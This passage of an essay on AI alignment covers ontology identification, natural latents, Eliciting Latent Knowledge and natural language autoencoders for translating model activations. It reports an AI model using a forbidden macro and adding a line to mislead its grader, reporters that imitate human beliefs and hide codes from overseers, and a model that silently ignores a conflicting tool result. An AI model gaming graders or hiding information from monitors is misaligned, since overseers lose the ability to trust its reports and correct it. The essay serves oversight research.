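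Exact definition stops at the fifth step. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms, so the sender could try "at least 10²² such atoms are inside this steel box". That would stay true if a thief swapped the stone for another of the same size. The sender could require the same atoms, but polishing a diamond removes some of them. No measurement will settle how many atoms it can lose and still be the same diamond, because that depends on what its owner cares about.

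At the last step, whether someone has been deceived depends on what people believe and how they came to believe it, not on where the diamond's atoms are. The diamond can be in the vault while a forged video convinces its owner that it has gone, or it can be gone without anybody being deceived. People deceive each other with glass replicas, doctored videos and true but misleading remarks, which share no physical feature that a sender could describe. If beliefs are states of brains, each case has some physical description, but nobody knows how to write one that covers them all. Freudenthal instead taught words of this kind through staged conversations.

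### A goal that loses its target

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used diamond to pose a problem about AI goals on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment. The task is to specify a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Because diamond has a physical definition, the designer doesn't have to spell out complicated human values. The problem is still hard, for two reasons that Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates:

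- **Unknown substrate.** People may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, so they may define carbon in terms that later physics replaces.
- **Unknown representation.** Even if people know exactly what diamonds are, they may not know how to find them in the agent's model of the world.

Arbital illustrates the unknown representation with an agent that considers every program, up to some size, that could predict its webcam data. The designers know what each program's output means, because it has to match that data, but they have no general way to find diamonds in the rest of the program. If they made pictures of diamonds the goal instead, the agent could achieve it by putting a picture of one in front of the webcam.

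To illustrate the problem of an unknown substrate, suppose that designers who know only the physics of 1900 restrict an agent to models made of indivisible atoms. They tell it to maximise diamond, defined as the number of type-6 (carbon) atoms bonded to four others. Experiments then reveal nuclei and quantum effects. The agent cannot consider a universe made of quarks, so its best remaining explanation is a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. It would then try to produce diamond outside that computer, and the carbon in our world would not count toward its goal.

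A person would simply redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and describes it as having no known formula. An agent could also need it long before discovering new physics, because it may find a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about. Engineers, for example, think about an aeroplane's wings when they study lift and about its atoms when they study corrosion. The agent could ask its programmers what they meant, but only if it can still identify the programmers in its new model.

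One of Arbital's suggestions closely resembles a primer. Designers could search the agent's model for anything that fits a description of carbon, such as a thing made of six parts of one kind, six of a second and six of a third, and bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. To do this, they would have to understand the model well enough to recognise a part or a bond in it. Otherwise they would have only a pattern, and Newman showed that a pattern alone conveys very little.

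A commenter on the page objects that the problem comes from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into the agent's model, an approach the commenter thinks everyone agrees won't work. The commenter argues that an agent that learned what "programmer" means from experience could learn what the word means under new physics in the same way. This seems right for language models, which learned "diamond" from how people use the word. But the objection also counts against defining everything from hydrogen, because that is the direct approach the commenter rejects.

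### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc had already proposed a method for rebinding in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) when Arbital described the problem. The method works for models with a limited number of possible states. In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

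The method looks for a map from the new model to the old one and another map back. A computer adjusts both until two ways of predicting agree as closely as possible. The first is to predict the result of a move directly in the new model. The second is to translate the starting place into the old model, predict there and translate the result back. The computer makes the same comparison in the other direction, and also compares what the agent would see. The best map it found was:

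| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The value of a new place is then the average value of the old places it might correspond to:

```
new value of s = sum, over old places t, of P(t | s) × old value of t
```

This map gives the right-hand end a value of 1 and everywhere else 0, as most people would expect. If the goal were to stand second from the left, the same map would give full value to the second place and half value to the third, and it is not obvious that anyone would want that.

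The ends were easy because the agent can see them. Its observations and movements keep their meaning when the model changes, so they serve as anchors, but the method can't handle new sensors. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The search also got stuck at several worse answers, and the map above was the best of ten runs. Even a perfect version could carry over only distinctions the old model already made, so someone would first have to define deception in a model that people understand.

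### Concepts that two models must share

Some high-level concepts may carry over without any definition in terms of smaller things. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when this is guaranteed. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. For example, suppose that a coin has an unknown bias and that somebody flips it in two batches of 1,000. The bias meets two conditions, the second only approximately:

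- **Mediation.** Someone who knows the bias can learn nothing more about one batch by looking at the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either batch is enough to work out the bias. For a nearly fair coin, the estimate is typically within about 1.6 percentage points.

If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the two observations and Λ is the latent, then in the exact case:

```
mediation:    P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
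redundancy:   Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)
```

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it meets both conditions. Temperature is another example. You can estimate the temperature of a gas at rest from any fair-sized portion of it. Once you know the temperature, the details of one portion provide almost no information about those of a distant one.

Suppose that an overseer and an AI system make the same predictions about two observations, and that the system's latents, whatever they are, explain all of the dependence between the observations. If the overseer's concept is a natural latent, anyone who knew the system's latents could compute it. The concept can be worked out from either observation alone, so it is part of the information the two share, and the system's latents must contain all of that information.

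Only natural latents have this guarantee. The system might use either the first or the second observation itself as its latent, so the overseer's concept has to be computable from each observation alone (the redundancy condition).

The theorem still applies when the two conditions hold with small errors. For example, someone who saw only the second batch could nearly always tell whether the first batch contained more heads than tails. Their average uncertainty would be 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair toss. By the theorem, someone who knew only the bias would have an average uncertainty about this of at most about 0.12 bits.

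Some error is almost always unavoidable. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) gives the example of two people who see the same random bit, except that 1% of the time one of them sees an unrelated bit instead. The information they share falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but nothing informative remains that both can work out with certainty. The sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), shows that even a coin's bias is not quite redundant across two batches of flips. However long the batches are, the second adds about half a bit of information about the bias to the first. That is small compared with the roughly 4.4 bits that a first batch of 1,000 flips provides.

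Disagreement about the observations could be more serious. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes two agents with different beliefs about a channel that carries a million bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other possibility a chance of about one in a quadrillion. About 50 bits of evidence would persuade either agent of the other's view, yet the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits and the second's is empty. A later addition to the post proves a loose limit on such differences for one way of constructing latents.

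Commenters reasonably replied that agents with such different expectations ought to have different concepts. The example is still a problem for overseers, because a system that predicts better than they do disagrees with them. The overseers and the system need to agree only about the two chosen observations, but somebody has to choose those. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* thinks that starting from "dogs are things" and working backwards is circular, because it assumes the concept that the theory is supposed to find.

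A natural latent also combines everything that a set of observations has in common. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation divides this shared information into separate concepts, according to which observations each one helps to explain. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) gives the example of points in four clusters, which form two groups. The position of a group and the position of a cluster within it become separate latents. If two agents both divide the information in the most efficient way, each concept of one agent, together with the more general concepts above it, can be computed from the other's. *Condensation and relevance* expresses the hope that agents who agree on things like instrument readings will also share many abstract concepts.

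### Growing a concept from a seed

Someone who tells a friend that avocados are edible doesn't need to define "avocado". One or two examples are enough, because both live in a world with avocados and would group the fruit the same way. Explaining horses to people who have never seen one takes far longer. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, bases a theory of communication on this difference, in which the sender transmits a small seed and the receiver grows the concept from it.

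In Hu's example, two agents have the same video of a cat, and the sender marks the cat in the first frame. The receiver then divides the rest of the video into cat and background, assigning each patch that could belong to either to the one that allows a shorter description of it. If a patch of fur takes 200 bits to describe given what the cat has looked like so far, and 900 bits given only the background, the receiver assigns it to the cat. This lets the receiver follow the cat as it changes pose or goes behind the furniture.

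Hu measures the quality of a division by its excess information:

```
excess = K(cat) + K − K(video)
```

*K* is the length of the shortest program that produces the data. The excess is small when the two parts have little in common and add nothing that was not in the video. Hu proves that the seeds for the two sides must together contain at least about as many bits as the excess. A small seed can therefore pick out only a concept that separates cleanly from everything else. No program can calculate *K* in general, so the receiver needs a substitute, such as how well a language model predicts text.

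The sender and receiver must also use the same procedure for growing the seed. A message could teach this procedure as a program, as CosmicOS teaches other operations. But the receiver also needs relevant experience in which to grow the seed, and a chess engine has no experience of cats, let alone promises.

### Do harm, consent and deception qualify?

None of these works applies its conditions to harm, consent or deception, but the conditions are definite enough to try. If the system's latents satisfy the mediation condition, the overseer's concept only has to satisfy the redundancy condition. A comment on the forum version of *Natural Latents* points this out, and adds that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

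Harm often does well on this test. An X-ray, the way the person walks or what they say may each be enough to reveal a broken leg. Many lies also leave traces in more than one place. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, and conclude that babies must have done nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. Children also learn "hurt" and "lie" without definitions, which suggests that anyone with the right experience could find these concepts too.

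Skilful deception is harder to handle, because the deceiver tries to remove the redundancy. A careful robber would tamper with every sensor the owner checks, not just the camera. The guarantee therefore fails in the cases that worry an overseer most. The overseer could add observations that the deceiver can't control, perhaps including the AI system's own activations. But the theorem then requires the overseer and the system to make the same predictions about those too, and people cannot predict the activations of a large network.

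Small seeds might not work for deception either. A lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words, so deceptive and honest conversations have much in common. By Hu's theorem, the seed must then be large unless the receiver already knows most of what the two kinds of conversation share. Children know this shared part because they have been taking part in conversations for years.

Consent raises a different difficulty. Suppose everyone knows that a person signed a contract after two drinks, having read only half of it. People may still disagree about whether the person consented, and no instrument reading would settle it. Two agents could draw the line in different places even if they made identical predictions about everything except each other's verdicts. Arbital makes a similar point by asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone could know every relevant fact about chimpanzee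 brains and still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, just as a diamond maximizer that discovers neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts.

One way round this is to include people's judgements among the observations. If two independent panels nearly always agree on whether somebody consented, their verdict is redundant, and a system that explains their agreement must represent it. This would give the overseer a usable concept for cases where people agree, but it would be a concept of what people judge, and a panel that had seen only a doctored video would judge wrongly. Being able to answer questions about harm also wouldn't be enough to make the system avoid causing it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* distinguishes keeping track of "quoted human concepts" from building goals out of them.

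Bluffing games would be a good place to test deception because the organisers can know who lied and when. Players could make claims about their hidden cards using a fixed set of signals, and researchers could record the signals and the moves separately. They would first check whether people can spot the lies from either record alone. Then they would train a network to predict each record from the other, without giving it any information about lying, and test whether its activations reveal which players lied in new games. Some of the lies should leave no trace in one of the records.

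If the activations revealed even those lies, deception would carry over better than the theorem guarantees. If they revealed only the lies that people could spot from both records, redundancy would be a good predictor of which concepts carry over, and overseers would need sensors that are harder to fool. If they failed to reveal even the lies that people could spot, the network probably predicts in a way that doesn't explain all the connections between the records, and the theorem would not apply to it.

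Consent needs a different test, because it is unclear where its boundary lies. Researchers could give judges from several legal traditions the same cases and add facts step by step. If the verdicts converged, the facts would mostly determine what counts as consent, and a system that knew the facts could learn the concept. If disagreement levelled off well above zero, somebody would have to choose a boundary before an overseer could ask the system about consent.

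## Can a translation of an AI system's internal states be checked?

The organisers of a bluffing game know who lied, so they can check every answer about it. The vault's owner can't check answers to the most important question, whether the camera shows what is really there. The owner therefore can't tell an honest reporter from one that imitates people's beliefs, since both do perfectly on questions that people answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues add that if people mislabel a few of the training examples, the imitator scores higher than the honest reporter, because it makes the same mistakes.

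Christiano had earlier described this difficulty as a translation problem. Suppose developers train a language model on plenty of English and Klingon (the alien language from *Star Trek*), but there are no translated texts and nobody speaks both languages. The model becomes fluent in each, so it can presumably translate, but the developers don't know how to reward it for doing so because they can't judge which of two English versions of a Klingon sentence is better. If one model translates "qapla" as "great success" and another as "minor success", each can support its translation with passages that use the word, but the developers can't read the rest of those passages. They could have the model complete the sentence "Researchers concluded that this phrase means", but the best completion would be whatever researchers would conclude, even if they would be wrong.

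### Rewarding answers for the information they carry

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions to the problem it had posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and received 197 proposals. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, one popular idea was to train a second model to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and to reward the reporter when the guesses were good. A reporter that imitates people gives the same answers about two videos that look the same, so its answers should reveal less about the activations than honest ones would.

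ARC objected that a reporter could earn this reward without being honest. It could vary its phrasing according to a private code, or make up answers to questions that people can't settle, choosing answers that convey information about the activations.

### Turning an activation into text and back

In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a method that closely resembles this proposal. A natural language autoencoder, as described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consists of two models that both start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs of English. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Each round of training has four steps:

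1. Run some text through the model under study, which never changes, and record an activation from one of its middle or later layers.
2. Insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt where a word's vector would normally go, and have the verbalizer write several explanations.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each explanation back into an activation.
4. Make the verbalizer more likely to write the explanations that led to good reconstructions, and adjust the reconstructor so that its output moves closer to the original.

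If *h* is the original activation, *z* an explanation of it and *R*(*z*) the activation that the reconstructor produces from *z*, then:

```
loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

share of variance recovered = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)
```

The double bars with the small 2 mean squaring the difference in each entry and adding up the results. *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.40 and the autoencoder gave an error of 0.12, the autoencoder would recover 0.7 of the variance.

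Without preparation, a verbalizer starts this training by writing nonsense, because it has not been trained on input with an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They first trained the verbalizer to write these guesses and the reconstructor to turn them into activations. After this initial training, an autoencoder typically recovered 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

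Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that nothing in the objective requires an explanation to be readable or related to what the activation means. Gibberish would earn the full reward if the reconstructor could decode it. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from it keep the explanations readable.

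### Testing an explanation by editing it

One way to test an explanation is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit". The explanation for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's real activation. About half of the attempts worked, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Replacing the activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5.

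The edit might just have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applied the difference as before, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The explanations had apparently identified something the model used in its choice. The result may be fragile, since small changes to the prompt affected the model's choice and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

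Explanations also contain invented details. One explanation for the carrot couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which are not in the prompt. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and put less trust in any single claim. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critique from the MATS research programme, reports that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with only 24% of claims about specific details.

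Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that errors about a model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the text, such as an invented quotation, which a reader can check against the prompt. During training, the model Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after its instructions had forbidden it, and added a line to its program that read "No_macro_used=True". The explanations of its internal states described the line as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the work. Anyone can confirm that the macro and the line are there, but the transcript doesn't show why the model wrote the line.

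### False explanations that rebuild the activation

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much the warm start matters, using two autoencoders trained on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. For one of them, Claude was asked to make its guesses false. Another Claude model then judged whether the claims in the explanations were true of the text.

| | Claude's best guesses | Deliberately false guesses |
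|---|---|---|
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Variance recovered at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |

An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations almost equally well from explanations that are nearly all false. This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it made up everything else. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text still recovered 67% of the variance.

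The false claims might also carry information. If the verbalizer always turned recipes into stories about Portuguese fishermen, the reconstructor could learn to decode "fishermen" as "recipe", which is the kind of code ARC had warned about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code in the wording. But these changes preserve the subject of a false story, so the tests don't rule out a code based on the subject.

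Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text is enough to identify the activation. Directions to "the house with the red door where the mayor lives" can lead a visitor to the right house even if the mayor lives elsewhere.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this difference by testing whether the reconstructor could select which of two explanations better fitted an activation. It selected correctly in all 320 comparisons when the alternative came from another conversation, but in only 60.2% of comparisons when the alternative was the original explanation with one claim falsified. The second result is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected by chance.

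The reconstructor had an advantage over any human reader because it could compare each explanation with the real activation. But Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's explanation as the true one. Since such explanations often contain false details, some of the edits may have replaced one falsehood with another, making the task harder than it looks. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also tests single claims by reversing each one and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes.

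### Asking direct questions

An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Its developers train it on questions with known answers. For example, they tell a language model to work quantum mechanics into a conversation, record an activation from that conversation, and train the oracle to describe what the language model is doing. An overseer can ask an oracle about whatever matters, which an autoencoder's explanation may omit. But an oracle's training is very close to the kind that worried Christiano and colleagues, because it can include only questions whose answers the developers already know.

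Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by about ten percentage points. The oracles also sometimes made up answers and gave them with great confidence. A question can also suggest its own answer. For example, an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian might answer yes because that sounds plausible.

An autoencoder gets no such hint, which made one of its findings more convincing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and its autoencoder's explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training data. They could confirm this because the data was searchable, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

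### Mathematics and physics as a check set

An overseer who can't search for an answer could still test a translator on questions with known answers. Mathematics and physics provide an unlimited supply of these. If a translator reports that a network is adding 17 and 25 and has reached 43, either the network or the translator has made a mistake, and the network's answer may show which.

Anthropic's researchers used arithmetic in a similar way. They gave Opus 4.6 a problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. This was supported by a separate method that traces which parts of a network influence its output.

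A correct result doesn't show that the translator has described the method correctly, as the clock and pizza networks illustrate. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a model answer mathematics problems without writing out any steps. They counted how often the explanations mentioned a technique that would plausibly lead to the model's answer. This score rose early in training and later fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The score can also overstate the explanations' accuracy, because a technique can suit a problem without being the one the model used.

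If a translator answers 300 randomly chosen arithmetic questions correctly, an overseer can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than 1% of such questions wrong. A translator with a 1% error rate would pass only about one time in 20:

```
0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05
```

This calculation covers only the kind of question that the overseer sampled. Arithmetic can expose some mistakes and miss others, just as the circle on the Golden Record can't reveal that an image has been mirrored, because a circle looks the same in a mirror. A translator could get a perfect score and still confuse "the owner agreed" with "the owner did not object".

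Mathematical labels have an advantage over labels based on people's impressions. Many people who glance at 8,633 would probably take it for a prime number, but it equals 89 × 97. If the labels come from multiplication, a reporter that imitates those people gets a lower score. Physicists could do something similar with measurements they keep secret from the people whose beliefs the reporter might be imitating.

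Christiano and colleagues considered a similar remedy, in which the person who plans a break-in labels the video of it, because that person knows about tampering that an observer would miss. But a reporter could still pass by imitating an observer who checks for every trick people can think of, and it would then miss tampering that relies on physics unknown to people. Similarly, a reporter trained on factoring could learn to imitate a person with a calculator. With harder checks, the reporter would have to imitate a more capable person to pass, but it could still be imitating.

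### Will a translator that passes the checks work elsewhere?

It plausibly will, because translating may be easier than working out what a person would believe. The predictor must already represent whatever it needs for its forecasts, so translating requires knowing only how each human concept appears in the predictor, whereas imitation requires a model of how people reason.

The best experimental support comes from facts that nobody had trained the autoencoder to report. Bazzani and Mossing used texts for which they knew the author's age group or native language, or the historical period. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess these, either from the text or from explanations of its own activations while reading it. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from the explanations. The autoencoder apparently brought out information that the model had but couldn't report when asked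 directly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also have some evidence about a model's beliefs. Explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test more often during safety and coding tests than during ordinary use. They suggested this less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The researchers also pushed the model's activations without changing the text. Explanations suggested suspicion more often when the push was towards the idea of being tested, and less often when it was away from it. These results support the direction of the changes, but don't show how strongly the model believed anything.

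The first argument against is that a larger predictor may represent the world in ways that take longer to translate into human concepts, while people remain as complicated as before. Beyond some point, imitating people could therefore become easier to learn than translating. Christiano and colleagues don't forecast this, but they say a reliable method must handle the possibility.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations of Qwen's activations revealed that a misleading hint had influenced its answer. They gave Qwen a series of multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method helped much on this test. They suspect that the activations may contain little information about what the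 model would have done without the mark, in which case even a perfect translator could not supply it.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training, in which another model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. The reward also applies only to claims that the judging model can check against the text. This leaves open whether the verbalizer also becomes more accurate about motives, which is the same question that Christiano and colleagues asked about the reporter.

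The evidence that translators can reveal facts they were never trained on seems fairly good, but it is much weaker for motives. None of these experiments included a system that was trying to mislead the translator.

### Testing translators in a simulated vault

Researchers could build the vault in a simulation, where they would always know the diamond's location. They would train a network to predict the camera's pictures and attach activation oracles to it. Some oracles would learn only from measurements of ordinary objects, such as mass, speed and position. Others would also learn from simple questions about the diamond.

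The test would use break-ins that end with the camera showing the diamond in place, although in half of them the thief has taken it. People would watch the videos and say whether the diamond was still there. For the videos that people got wrong, the researchers would count how often each oracle gave the true answer rather than the people's answer. As a benchmark, they would train another oracle on the true answers for similar break-ins, to check that the activations contain the information needed to answer correctly.

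If the oracles trained only on measurements detected the hidden thefts nearly as well as the benchmark, a check set from physics would be very useful. If they did badly but the oracles that had also seen simple questions about the diamond did well, an overseer would need checks closer to the subject of interest. If both kinds gave the same answers as the people, a perfect score on the checks would be poor evidence of honesty. The researchers should repeat the test with larger predictors, since imitation is supposed to become relatively easier as predictors grow. They should also train each kind of oracle several times, since two oracles with the same score might have learned different things.

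### When the code changes during the conversation

A check of a translation remains useful only if the code stays the same. In the self-modifying communication that the University of Oxford article describes, each message can change how the receiver should read the next one. The article suggests that beings with unusually direct access to each other's internal states might develop such a code, and that it would be compact because one transmission could carry both content and new rules.

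Suppose a sender writes the number four as 4 in the first message, 5 in the second and 6 in the third. A primer that fixes the meaning of each numeral would be wrong from the second message on. The primer could instead teach the rule that the numerals shift by one each time, but a reader who missed a message would misread every later one. If the rule depended on everything the two parties had said before, the reader would need every earlier message.

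An overseer can often record that history, unlike an astronomer who picks up a signal halfway through. There is also a little evidence that the internal code of current models is fairly stable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders seem to keep working on differently trained versions of the same model, although they did not study this carefully.

An overseer could check whether a system's code drifts by repeating questions with known answers throughout a long exchange. If translations of the system's arithmetic got worse as the exchange went on, the code would probably be changing. But a system could change how it uses "safe" without changing how it represents numbers, so the overseer would also need to repeat questions about safety whose answers people can establish independently.
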